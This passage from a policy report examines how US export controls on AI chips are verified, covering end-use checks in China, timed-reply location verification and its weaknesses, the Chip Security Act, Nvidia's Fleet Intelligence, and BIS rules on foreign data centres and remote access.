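The same rule removed nine Chinese organisations from the list because BIS had verified them. They included the drug manufacturer WuXi Biologics and the Hefei Institutes of Physical Science, a state research body. These removals show that checks in China could succeed, but not that the deadlines worked, since BIS announced both on the same day. A later round of removals is better evidence for the deadlines. When BIS added dozens of Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, it also took 27 entities off the Unverified List after verifying them. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese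 Companies*, a law firm's briefing, reports these removals and links them to the new policy. Not all 27 were necessarily Chinese, so nine is the safer figure for China.

### Checks in China since 2022

The number of checks also rose. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives the combined number of post-shipment verifications that BIS selected in China and Hong Kong.

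| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks selected | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

The number of checks almost quadrupled in fiscal year 2023, which began a week before the new policy. The policy does not deserve all the credit, because China's pandemic restrictions had made travel difficult in the earlier years, and because the figures count the checks that BIS chose to make, some of which it may not have completed. The figures do at least suggest that BIS expected to gain access. The last column understates how closely BIS watches sensitive goods, because the export totals appear to cover trade of all kinds, most of which needs no checking.

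Of the 642 checks in the table, 99 were still open when the auditors reviewed them. BIS had never conducted 23 of these, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. It had conducted most of the other 76 but had not closed them on time, and 38 had been open for more than a year. BIS left some files open for years while it was threatening Chinese companies with penalties after 60 days. In 13 cases, specialists had failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on the watch list. The auditors blamed weak supervision inside BIS and a computer system that could not remind staff of unfinished work. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and arranged closer scrutiny of the companies involved after the auditors pointed out the cases.

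### What China accepted, and why

China agreed in 2004 to let American officials visit organisations on its soil, which is evidence that a major power may accept inspections by a rival. It agreed without a treaty and, as far as the official American account shows, without any right to inspect in return. Some of the organisations that BIS has since cleared belong to the Chinese state. A negotiator proposing visits to Chinese data centres could point to two decades of practice, including an agreed procedure for handling disputes.

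End-use checks in China are weaker evidence that China would accept the inspections an AI agreement needs. Each check concerns particular American goods, and the buyer knows when ordering them that they might lead to an inspection. China could keep inspectors out of its most sensitive sites by not using those goods there, but an agreement on large-scale AI training would have to cover those sites.

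Juster's offer of flexible licensing and the 2022 deadlines can secure visits only if Chinese companies want American technology and Beijing wants them to have it. If China can make good substitutes, or decides to do without, the Entity List hurts it much less, and the United States loses the leverage it uses to get inspectors in. This supports the argument that one-sided checks encourage a country to build its own supply.

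The case offers even less guidance on what the United States would accept. China allowed inspections to obtain goods that it could not easily get elsewhere, and to ask for the same access in return, it would need something that the United States wanted as badly. The penalties would also have to fall on governments, whereas under the 2022 policy a Chinese company is penalized when the Chinese government blocks a visit.

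## Location checks on chips: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking tool

An inspection shows where chips are on the day of the visit, but a networked chip can provide evidence of its location at any time. In 2025, the AI Action Plan asked officials to explore location verification features. By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks of some kind on advanced chips sold abroad, and Nvidia had announced that some foreign customers would have to accept them anyway.

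### Timing a chip's reply

The leading method relies on the speed at which signals travel. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result, a proof of identity called attestation. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and records how long the exchange took. The number changes every time, so the owner cannot reuse an old reply.

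Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. The challenge has to reach the chip and the reply has to return, so the chip can be no further away than half the distance a signal covers in the measured time:

Maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, a signal could have travelled 2,000 km through cable, which puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take indirect routes and the network equipment and signing take time. If the server's operator knew that no chip of this type could sign in less than 2 milliseconds, it could subtract that time and lower the limit to 800 km. Radio signals travel faster, at nearly 300,000 km per second, and over a pure radio link the limit for a 10-millisecond reply would be 1,500 km, so a cautious operator would leave some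 margin.

Satellite navigation would be more precise, but GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for the timed method, accepts lower precision because export enforcers mostly need to know which country a chip is in. The imprecision also makes the check less intrusive. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the check does not reveal a chip's exact location or the data the chip is processing.

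### Why the check proves nearness but not distance

A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but cannot make the signal travel faster, so the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km of the city, which rules out mainland China. If a server in Shanghai waits 60 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 km away, or it could be in the next building with an owner who is delaying the reply. Servers in China therefore could not show that a chip is outside China. The regulator needs a server close enough to the approved site that the reply time rules out every location outside permitted countries.

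Location checks are difficult near a border. Suppose an approved data centre in northern Vietnam is 100 km from China and has a landmark server next door. A reply that took 10 milliseconds could come from a chip 900 km inside China. To rule China out, the reply would have to arrive in less than 1 millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. If signing took 2 milliseconds and the operator could not safely subtract them, even a chip in the approved building would fail the test. More servers would narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them, but a delay inside the chip would slow its reply to every server, so some border sites would still need inspectors.

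Whoever receives a smuggled chip in China can keep it off outside networks instead of faking a reply, and the server will record only that the chip has stopped answering. Power cuts and repairs would produce the same record. If one chip in a thousand stopped answering for innocent reasons on a given day, a fleet of a million would produce 1,000 cases to explain. Many would come from the same few buildings and so be easier to sort out, but BIS would still have to decide which cases justified sending one of its 25 enforcement officials abroad.

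### How a smuggler could cheat

The method depends on the secret key never leaving the chip. A smuggler who copied the key could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer challenges while the chip ran in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognising chips by differences in their hardware, and in small-scale tests their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. This early result is promising, but telling apart hundreds of thousands of chips in working data centres would be much harder.

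Avellar and Grunewald describe other weaknesses. A smuggler who took over a landmark server could falsify the times it records. Ordinary internet traffic is slower than the physical limit, so an operator could get a tighter estimate by assuming normal speeds, but a smuggler with an unusually direct private fibre link could then make a distant chip seem close. Assuming the physical limit instead would prevent this, but the estimate may be too vague to be useful. The check also cannot begin until someone has installed and connected the chip, so it would miss a chip that disappeared from a warehouse until someone noticed that it had never come online.

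Avellar and Grunewald suggest reducing these risks with a central registry of where each chip should be and a dense network of servers near countries with a high risk of smuggling. The registry matters as much as the timing, because a reply from Thailand is suspicious only if the regulator knows the chip should be in Malaysia.

### Timed replies compared with other checks

Six of the ten methods that Avellar and Grunewald rated verify location, and they think BIS could introduce all six within about a year.

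| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
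| Random requests to return chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timed replies | Novel | High | Not invasive |

A "high" rating means that smuggling brokers, shell companies and well-funded buyers linked to a state would find the method difficult to evade. That seems generous for timed replies, given the weaknesses the paper describes. The "not invasive" rating is also disputable. A data centre would not have to admit anyone, but it would have to let its chips answer an outside server, and a government might find that intrusive if the chips did military work.

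Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but a company could fake the footage with AI, so auditors would have to give staff unexpected instructions during the session. Returning randomly selected chips would add little work for data centres that already replace faulty ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips that found about 0.45 per cent were replaced each year. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip. The paper suggests starting with a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

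Checks can also support each other. The defendants in the 2026 indictment over servers sent to China allegedly fooled inspectors with non-working replicas bearing copied serial-number labels. An inspector who tried to switch on a sample of the chips and get a signed reply from each would probably have discovered the replicas.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) compares methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favours a central system of timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It considers this more robust than video or mail-in inspections, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate random returns and timed replies equally. Both studies support combining timed replies with physical inspections, and both expect timed replies to cost less than inspections at scale.

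CSET is more cautious about what location checks would achieve. It expects them to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says they have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It recommends that regulators first let companies try different methods. After a testing period, BIS could require the best ones or continue to let companies choose. One body should be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales. Otherwise a chip could pass through four companies, and each could claim that another was supposed to track it.

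Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and a landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. An earlier IAPS estimate was lower, at less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and run it for several years. At $12.5 million a year, a network covering a million chips would cost $12.50 per chip annually, while each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. These figures exclude the cost of staff to investigate alerts. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial".

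### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make these proposals a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill responded to a House committee's finding that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, sponsored the House version.

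The bill became more flexible over time. The original Senate bill (US Congress) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that chips be "outfitted with" location verification. The August version before the House Rules Committee (2025) extended the deadline to a year. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the June 2026 version offered for the House defence bill, no longer requires the chip itself to report its location. An exporter could comply through timed replies, regular on-site audits, sworn confirmation from an American company that keeps the chips under its continuous control, or another method that Commerce accepts.

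Huizenga's text applies to chips, computers and similar products that the EAR classify as advanced computing items and that are designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes ordinary central processors and most chips for network switches. The duty would begin when a covered product is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The method must allow "reliable verification" of whether the product has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo or another destination that Commerce names.

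Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on the methods it plans to use, 270 days to propose rules and a year to issue final ones. Those rules could require companies to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, once they have had reasonable time to repair any fault. They could also require reports of tampering. Under the bill's text, the final rule "may" include this reporting duty, so Commerce could leave it out. Commerce would later have to report to Congress every year for three years on possible improvements.

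Supporters stress how much the bill leaves to industry. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises it for letting companies choose their method. *The Chip Security Act*, from the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, makes a similar case. The group adds elsewhere that on-site audits would suit data centres with no outside connection. It also says that companies, "not the government", would prove where their chips are. That is only partly true of the June text, which would let Commerce itself verify the ownership and location of exported chips, keep a record of the location and current user of every one, and require companies throughout the supply chain to provide the information.

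CAIS Action Fund also says that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The June wording is weaker and does not ban them. It says that nothing in the section should be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, a feature that confines a chip to one area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It also preserves the department's other powers.

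Under the same list of limits, the act does not direct Commerce to apply its requirements to chips in the United States. The main duty begins only with an export or a transfer abroad. Under this law, a data centre in Texas with 10,000 H100s would not have to confirm their location, while one in Malaysia with ten could have to.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that a flaw in the location feature could help an attacker find or disable chips in sensitive American systems, because manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad. The organisation also worried about a provision in the Senate bill for a study of ways to modify how covered chips function. The June text drops that wording, though Commerce could still study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use. Companies could avoid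 the new software risk by relying on audits, but these would require more visits.

The June text could give foreign buyers more access to chips, because Commerce would have to tell Congress whether chips with approved security mechanisms should be eligible for sale to more countries. Commerce's rules would also have to address foreign privacy laws and laws that keep data within a country. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and if it met several other conditions, including giving Congress 30 days' notice.

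### From committee to the defence bill

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none, according to the bill-tracking page *HR-3447-119*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate version of the NDAA would include the bill along with the AI Overwatch Act, which concerns chip sales to China, and the Match Act, which concerns allies' sales of chipmaking equipment.

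By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The Korea Times reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

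House and Senate leaders then had to agree on a single defence bill, a stage at which proposals are often dropped. In 2025 Nvidia had led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove a different chip measure from that year's defence bill. This time the three bills survived. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December 2026. Her sources said the bills had changed little during the negotiations.

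The Chip Security Act was not yet law at that point. Leaders still had to publish the final package, Congress had to pass it, and the president had to sign it. The prospects were good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The June text is a reasonable guide to the act's design, but the final version could differ in important details, such as whether companies must report failed checks.

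### Nvidia and Fleet Intelligence

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling its requirements new, untested and "potentially infeasible". But Foster said that when he raised the idea in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives replied, in effect, that of course they could do it. He also said that they had "never put anything in writing", according to Infobae's account of his interview with MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

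Foster's recollection is weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia had already introduced a relevant product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers could choose to use it to monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether this would help against smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has also confirmed it is developing location checks that measure delays in communication with Nvidia-run servers. These checks will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Engineers had already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

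In October 2026 Nvidia was still playing down the need for tracking, telling MIT Technology Review that the diversion that authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds", cloud providers that specialise in AI computing, would have to use Fleet Intelligence if they were based outside the United States. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for BIS audits, according to the news agency IANS.

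CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The article describes what the tool verifies but not how. This omission matters because a customer could falsify an ordinary location report more easily than a signed and timed reply. Nvidia said it would also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

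The announcement weakens the industry's claim that location checks are infeasible. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in 2025 that nobody could track chips in real time at scale, and Nvidia now offers a tool that covers a large number of them. But tracking chips is much easier when customers install the monitoring software willingly than when smugglers are trying to deceive it. The article's other objection, that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it, still applies.

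The requirement does not appear to have alarmed investors in the companies that might have to comply. *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* (Moran, 2026) names Australia's IREN and the Dutch company Nebius as two that could be affected, and reports that their shares rose about 9 per cent after the announcement. Investors may have expected the cost to be small, but share prices are weak evidence of how a foreign government would view the tool.

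At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, the dispute was partly about whether a seller can be trusted to check its own products. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott asking whether companies could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, challenged Huang's earlier assurance that he had counted every chip at Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, citing reports that some had since turned up in Shanghai. Infobae reports that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and that the company says it complies with export controls. The senators' opening statements are not findings, but a dispute over a count is easier to settle if someone other than the seller can check it.

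Scott also complained that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, a practice that location checks cannot detect.

### Who controls the checks

A system of timed replies on Nvidia's chips would depend on the company at almost every step. Nvidia would give each chip its secret key, write the software that answers challenges and run the landmark servers, though BIS could audit the results. Even from Washington's point of view, Nvidia would have a conflict of interest, because the company that reports missing chips also profits from selling them. CSET therefore recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers.

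A foreign government such as Malaysia's might also want to confirm that Nvidia's software sent only a signed reply, and not details of how a ministry was using its chips. It would have to inspect the software and check that later updates did not make it send more. It would also have to accept the response times Nvidia measured unless it could run its own servers. Nvidia's November announcement, as CBS News and IANS describe it, does not offer host governments access to the results or a right to examine the tool. China has already objected to the prospect of tracking features in American chips.

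The data could be valuable in itself. If Commerce kept the record that the June text permits, it would know the location and user of every covered chip that American companies had sold abroad. For a country that relied on those chips, the record would show where most of its advanced computing was and who used it. No foreign government would have similar information about the United States.

Even the US government could not locate every AI chip with these checks. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Nvidia has no keys in Huawei's chips, so it could not get a signed reply from them.

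A server in Virginia could time replies from a nearby data centre, just as one in Kuala Lumpur could time replies from a data centre there. If a foreign government ran the Virginia server, it would need permission to contact the chip through the data centre's network and a way to verify the chip's signature. Neither the June text nor Nvidia's announcement provides for this.

### Foster's plan for licences to operate chips

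Foster plans to propose a stricter system in 2027, in which each advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. Under the Chip Security Act, if a chip meant to stay in Malaysia stopped replying and later turned up in Shanghai, BIS could investigate and penalise those responsible, but the chip would keep working. Foster's plan might prevent the chip from operating without a valid licence.

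Licence checks would deal with the smuggler who disconnects a chip, because a chip that avoided the check would stop working. They would also give much more power to whoever issued the licences. A licence check that failed by mistake could shut down a hospital's computing or an entire data centre, whereas the same error in a location check would lead to an inquiry. Attackers would have more reason to target the system, and foreign governments more reason to avoid chips that depended on it.

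The proposal could also affect American computing more directly than the Chip Security Act would. Foster's outline, as Infobae reports it, does not specify whether chips inside the United States would need licences. If they did, American data centres would have to accept a similar technical check, although the US government would presumably still issue the licences. Otherwise, the US government could gain the power to stop American-made chips in other countries while exempting the same models at home.

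## Rules for foreign data centres: from the Diffusion Rule to the remote-access rule

To control remote access, the United States has to regulate data centres as well as chips, and it has designed two very different systems to do this. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 rationed chips by country and offered larger supplies to operators that accepted monitoring. The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, does not ration chips by country. Its restrictions depend mainly on who a data centre's customers are.

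### Rationing by country

BIS issued the Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions that depended largely on the destination. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also controlled the weights of certain advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and copying them is enough to copy the model.

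The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips without individual licences. Buyers in China, Russia, Iran and the other countries under a US arms embargo could expect refusal. Dozens of countries in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), each had a national cap. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's briefing, compares the system to the Allied Powers' rationing in the First World War.

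The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Separately, each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, so universities and small companies would rarely have needed one.

### Larger supplies for monitored data centres

An operator that wanted more could apply to become a validated end user, a status BIS had opened to data centres in 2024. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* presents the status as a way to get chips and other equipment to trusted users more easily. The operator had to meet security conditions, keep an inventory and report to BIS twice a year. In return, it no longer needed a separate licence for each shipment.

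The Diffusion Rule split validated end user status into two types. Companies from the United States and certain allies could become universal validated end users, with one authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Companies from other non-embargoed countries could become national validated end users, approved for particular locations up to a set scale. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that national status could give one company more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed to its entire country. The firm also warned applicants that they would have to reassess their business with embargoed countries.

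A company with universal status had to keep at least 75 per cent of its chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. With a million H100s, it would have had to keep at least 500,000 there and could have placed up to 250,000 outside the allied group, but no more than 70,000 of those in the UAE.

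To show that it had met these percentages, an American company would have had to count its chips at home as well as abroad. Only companies that sought universal status would have had to do this, and they would have reported the count to their own government. Even so, the requirement would have brought domestic data centres into an export control system that otherwise does not cover them.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

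The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, amid protests from industry and US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Poland, a NATO member, had been in the same tier as countries that had no alliance with the US.

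BIS left the text of the Diffusion Rule in the EAR for another 18 months, which caused confusion over what still applied. Older controls remained in force, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. Exporters still needed licences to ship advanced chips to China, to most of the Middle East, and to companies anywhere with a headquarters or parent in China. Some suppliers wondered whether BIS had suspended this last requirement along with the rule. BIS eventually said the requirement still applied because it was older than the rule, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026).

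A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could not take delivery of advanced chips without a licence, but it appeared free to rent them from a Malaysian company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this difference to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand into lists of the top ten importers of the chips as demand fell in China. The article attributes the rise mainly to data centres that rented computing power to Chinese customers, but suggests that smugglers took some of the chips too.

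BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including the tiers, the caps, the control on model weights and the exemption for small orders. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS also abolished the validated end user status for data centres, which ended the only published scheme that offered operators more chips in return for a regular inventory.

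### The Gulf agreements

The administration had meanwhile made similar bargains privately. In Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, the day companies would have had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, President Trump announced an AI campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build it with American firms. Reuters reported preliminary terms under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, far more than the old national cap.

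The White House said that the UAE had agreed to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States, protect American technology from diversion, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In the same week, Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, announced that it would buy 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for its first large system.

The export approvals took longer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements, with BIS monitoring compliance. The department did not publish the requirements, so outsiders cannot tell how often the companies must report, whether American inspectors may enter without notice, or what would happen if chips went missing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software could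 supply some location data, but it would not show whether the companies had met the other conditions.

Both countries accepted monitoring because they wanted chips they could not make themselves, much as China accepted end-use visits in 2004 to obtain American technology. The UAE also offered something the United States wanted, money for American data centres. But investing in a data centre does not automatically bring a right to inspect its chips, and the published terms do not give the Emirati government that right.

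The Gulf agreements are also harder for another country to copy than the validated end user scheme was. Under that scheme, an Indian company could read the requirements before applying. A government that wants G42's terms has to negotiate with Washington without knowing exactly what G42 accepted.

### The remote-access rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) created section 744.24 of the EAR. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, a significant volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The same requirement applies to re-exports and to transfers within a foreign country. BIS will decide applications case by case.

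The rule applies in every foreign country, including America's closest allies. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that section 744.24 has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. An American cloud provider in Japan would need permission to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, just as a Japanese provider would.

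The same provider would not need this permission in Texas, where the export rules do not apply to the chips. BIS's phrase "wherever located" therefore covers less than it appears to, although other rules may require US data centres to identify their foreign customers.

A supplier cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign server. The EAR's *de minimis* provisions often exempt foreign products with only a small proportion of controlled American content from US rules, but Holland & Knight report that BIS has ruled out this exemption where a company has reason to know that the product will provide restricted computing power.

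The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad. If BIS has neither approved nor authorised a designer, the designer's manufacturer may need a licence to deliver the chips. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers without approval, because Israel is outside the groups of countries whose designers can qualify as authorised.

### What 12 million TPP means

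The threshold is "more than 12,000,000" aggregate TPP, summed over all the advanced chips and servers that the restricted companies can use. That is equivalent to 750 H100s at 16,000 TPP each.

WilmerHale calls the threshold low, noting that the Diffusion Rule let buyers receive more than twice as much in small orders without a licence. But the limit on that exemption applied to all the chips a buyer received in a year, while the new threshold applies only to the capacity that restricted companies can use. A data centre with 100,000 H100s and no restricted customers would not reach it.

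A customer can also train a large model with 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak, the chips would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, and would take nearly 11 years to reach 10²⁶, the threshold for the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. That is too slow for the largest models. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for China. 750 H100s would provide that many chip-hours in about five months. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments, so developing such a model would take more chip-hours than that.

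TPP measures how fast chips can compute, not how much computing they have done. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for one day could exceed the limit, while one that used 740 of them all year would remain below it despite doing about 270 times as much computing. A limit on TPP is easier to check than a limit on total computing, because an operator can count chips more easily than it can add up a customer's computing over months, but it is a poor guide to what the customer has achieved.

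BIS anticipated that operators might divide a customer's chips between sites, so it adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as if they were one. Two connected sites that each provide 500 H100s would together exceed the threshold. But if a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it would have 7,000 chips without any site exceeding the threshold. It could not easily train one large model on them, since connecting the sites might make them count as linked, but it could still run finished models at each site for different groups of users.

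### The customer's customer

The supplier has to investigate the data centre, which in turn has to investigate its customers. According to Holland & Knight, the notes to section 744.24 require the supplier to obtain enough information about these customer checks to know whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers.

The law firms differ on which customers trigger the licence requirement. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies located in a restricted country, or owned or controlled by individuals there. BIS's narrower test depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Renting to the Shanghai branch of an American bank, for example, should not require a licence under section 744.24, because the bank has its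 headquarters in the United States. Jones Day's version is closer to the information suppliers must collect than to the test for a licence. A cautious supplier might treat the two as the same, since Holland & Knight think BIS may consider control when it identifies an ultimate parent.

The two sources are easier to reconcile on what happens when a data centre refuses to answer. WilmerHale report that the supplier is then presumed to know of a violation, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the refusal a "red flag" that the supplier must resolve before it proceeds. In practice, both mean that a supplier that ships without resolving the problem can no longer claim ignorance.

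A licence can be required even when the restricted company never uses the chips itself. Suppose a Singaporean company rents 1,000 H100s in Japan and trains a model for a client in Shanghai. The client never connects to the data centre, but BIS treats the computing as "for" the client, so the supplier needs a licence if it knows of the arrangement. Holland & Knight quote a passage that extends this to a customer "providing SI models" to a D:5 company. That phrase fits training a private model for one Chinese client well, but it is less clear whether it covers selling a Chinese company a subscription to a model with customers worldwide.

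These checks give private companies a large part in enforcement. A data centre in Thailand may have to disclose who owns its customers to an American supplier that also does business with its competitors. The supplier keeps the records, which BIS can demand, but the Thai government has no role unless Thai law gives it one.

### Chips already in use

Chips can come under the rule years after a data centre installed them if their use changes. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. A supplier that ships new chips without a licence must warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one, as Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains.

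Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that do not obtain one "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that BIS leaves important questions open about which arrangements qualify for this period. WilmerHale adds that BIS does not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. One possible reason is that, under export law, there may be no new export or transfer for BIS to license if a data centre has had the same chips and the same Chinese customer since 2024. BIS can still refuse to let it have more chips.

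BIS also claims that section 744.23 of the EAR already covered some of these arrangements. Since October 2023 that section has required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this always included chips for a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

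The older section depends on the customer's share of the site, and the new one on how much capacity the customer rents. The table applies both sections to a data centre that rents H100s to one Chinese company, assuming that the supplier knew of the arrangement when it shipped the chips.

| H100s at the site | H100s rented | Share of site | TPP rented | Licence under 744.23, on BIS's reading | Licence under 744.24 |
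|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 75% | 4.8 million | Yes | No |
| 3,000 | 700 | 23% | 11.2 million | No | No |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 33% | 16 million | No | Yes |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 67% | 16 million | Yes | Yes |

Morrison Foerster call BIS's account of the older section "contestable". *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes it as a retroactive ban, since the 2023 text did not expressly mention renting out computing power. An operator in the position shown in the first row could have taken legal advice in 2024, concluded that it needed no licence, and now find that BIS thinks its supplier broke the law.

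### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply where a data centre provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses the next video in an app or suggests products in an online shop. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users, and it cannot generate new content. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. BIS reasons that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

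A Chinese video company could therefore use 5,000 H100s in a foreign data centre to recommend videos, but the supplier or operator would need a licence if the company also used them to train a chatbot. Counting the chips, timing their replies or checking who owns the company would not reveal the training. To confirm that the company had used the chips only for recommendations, someone would have to examine what they were computing.

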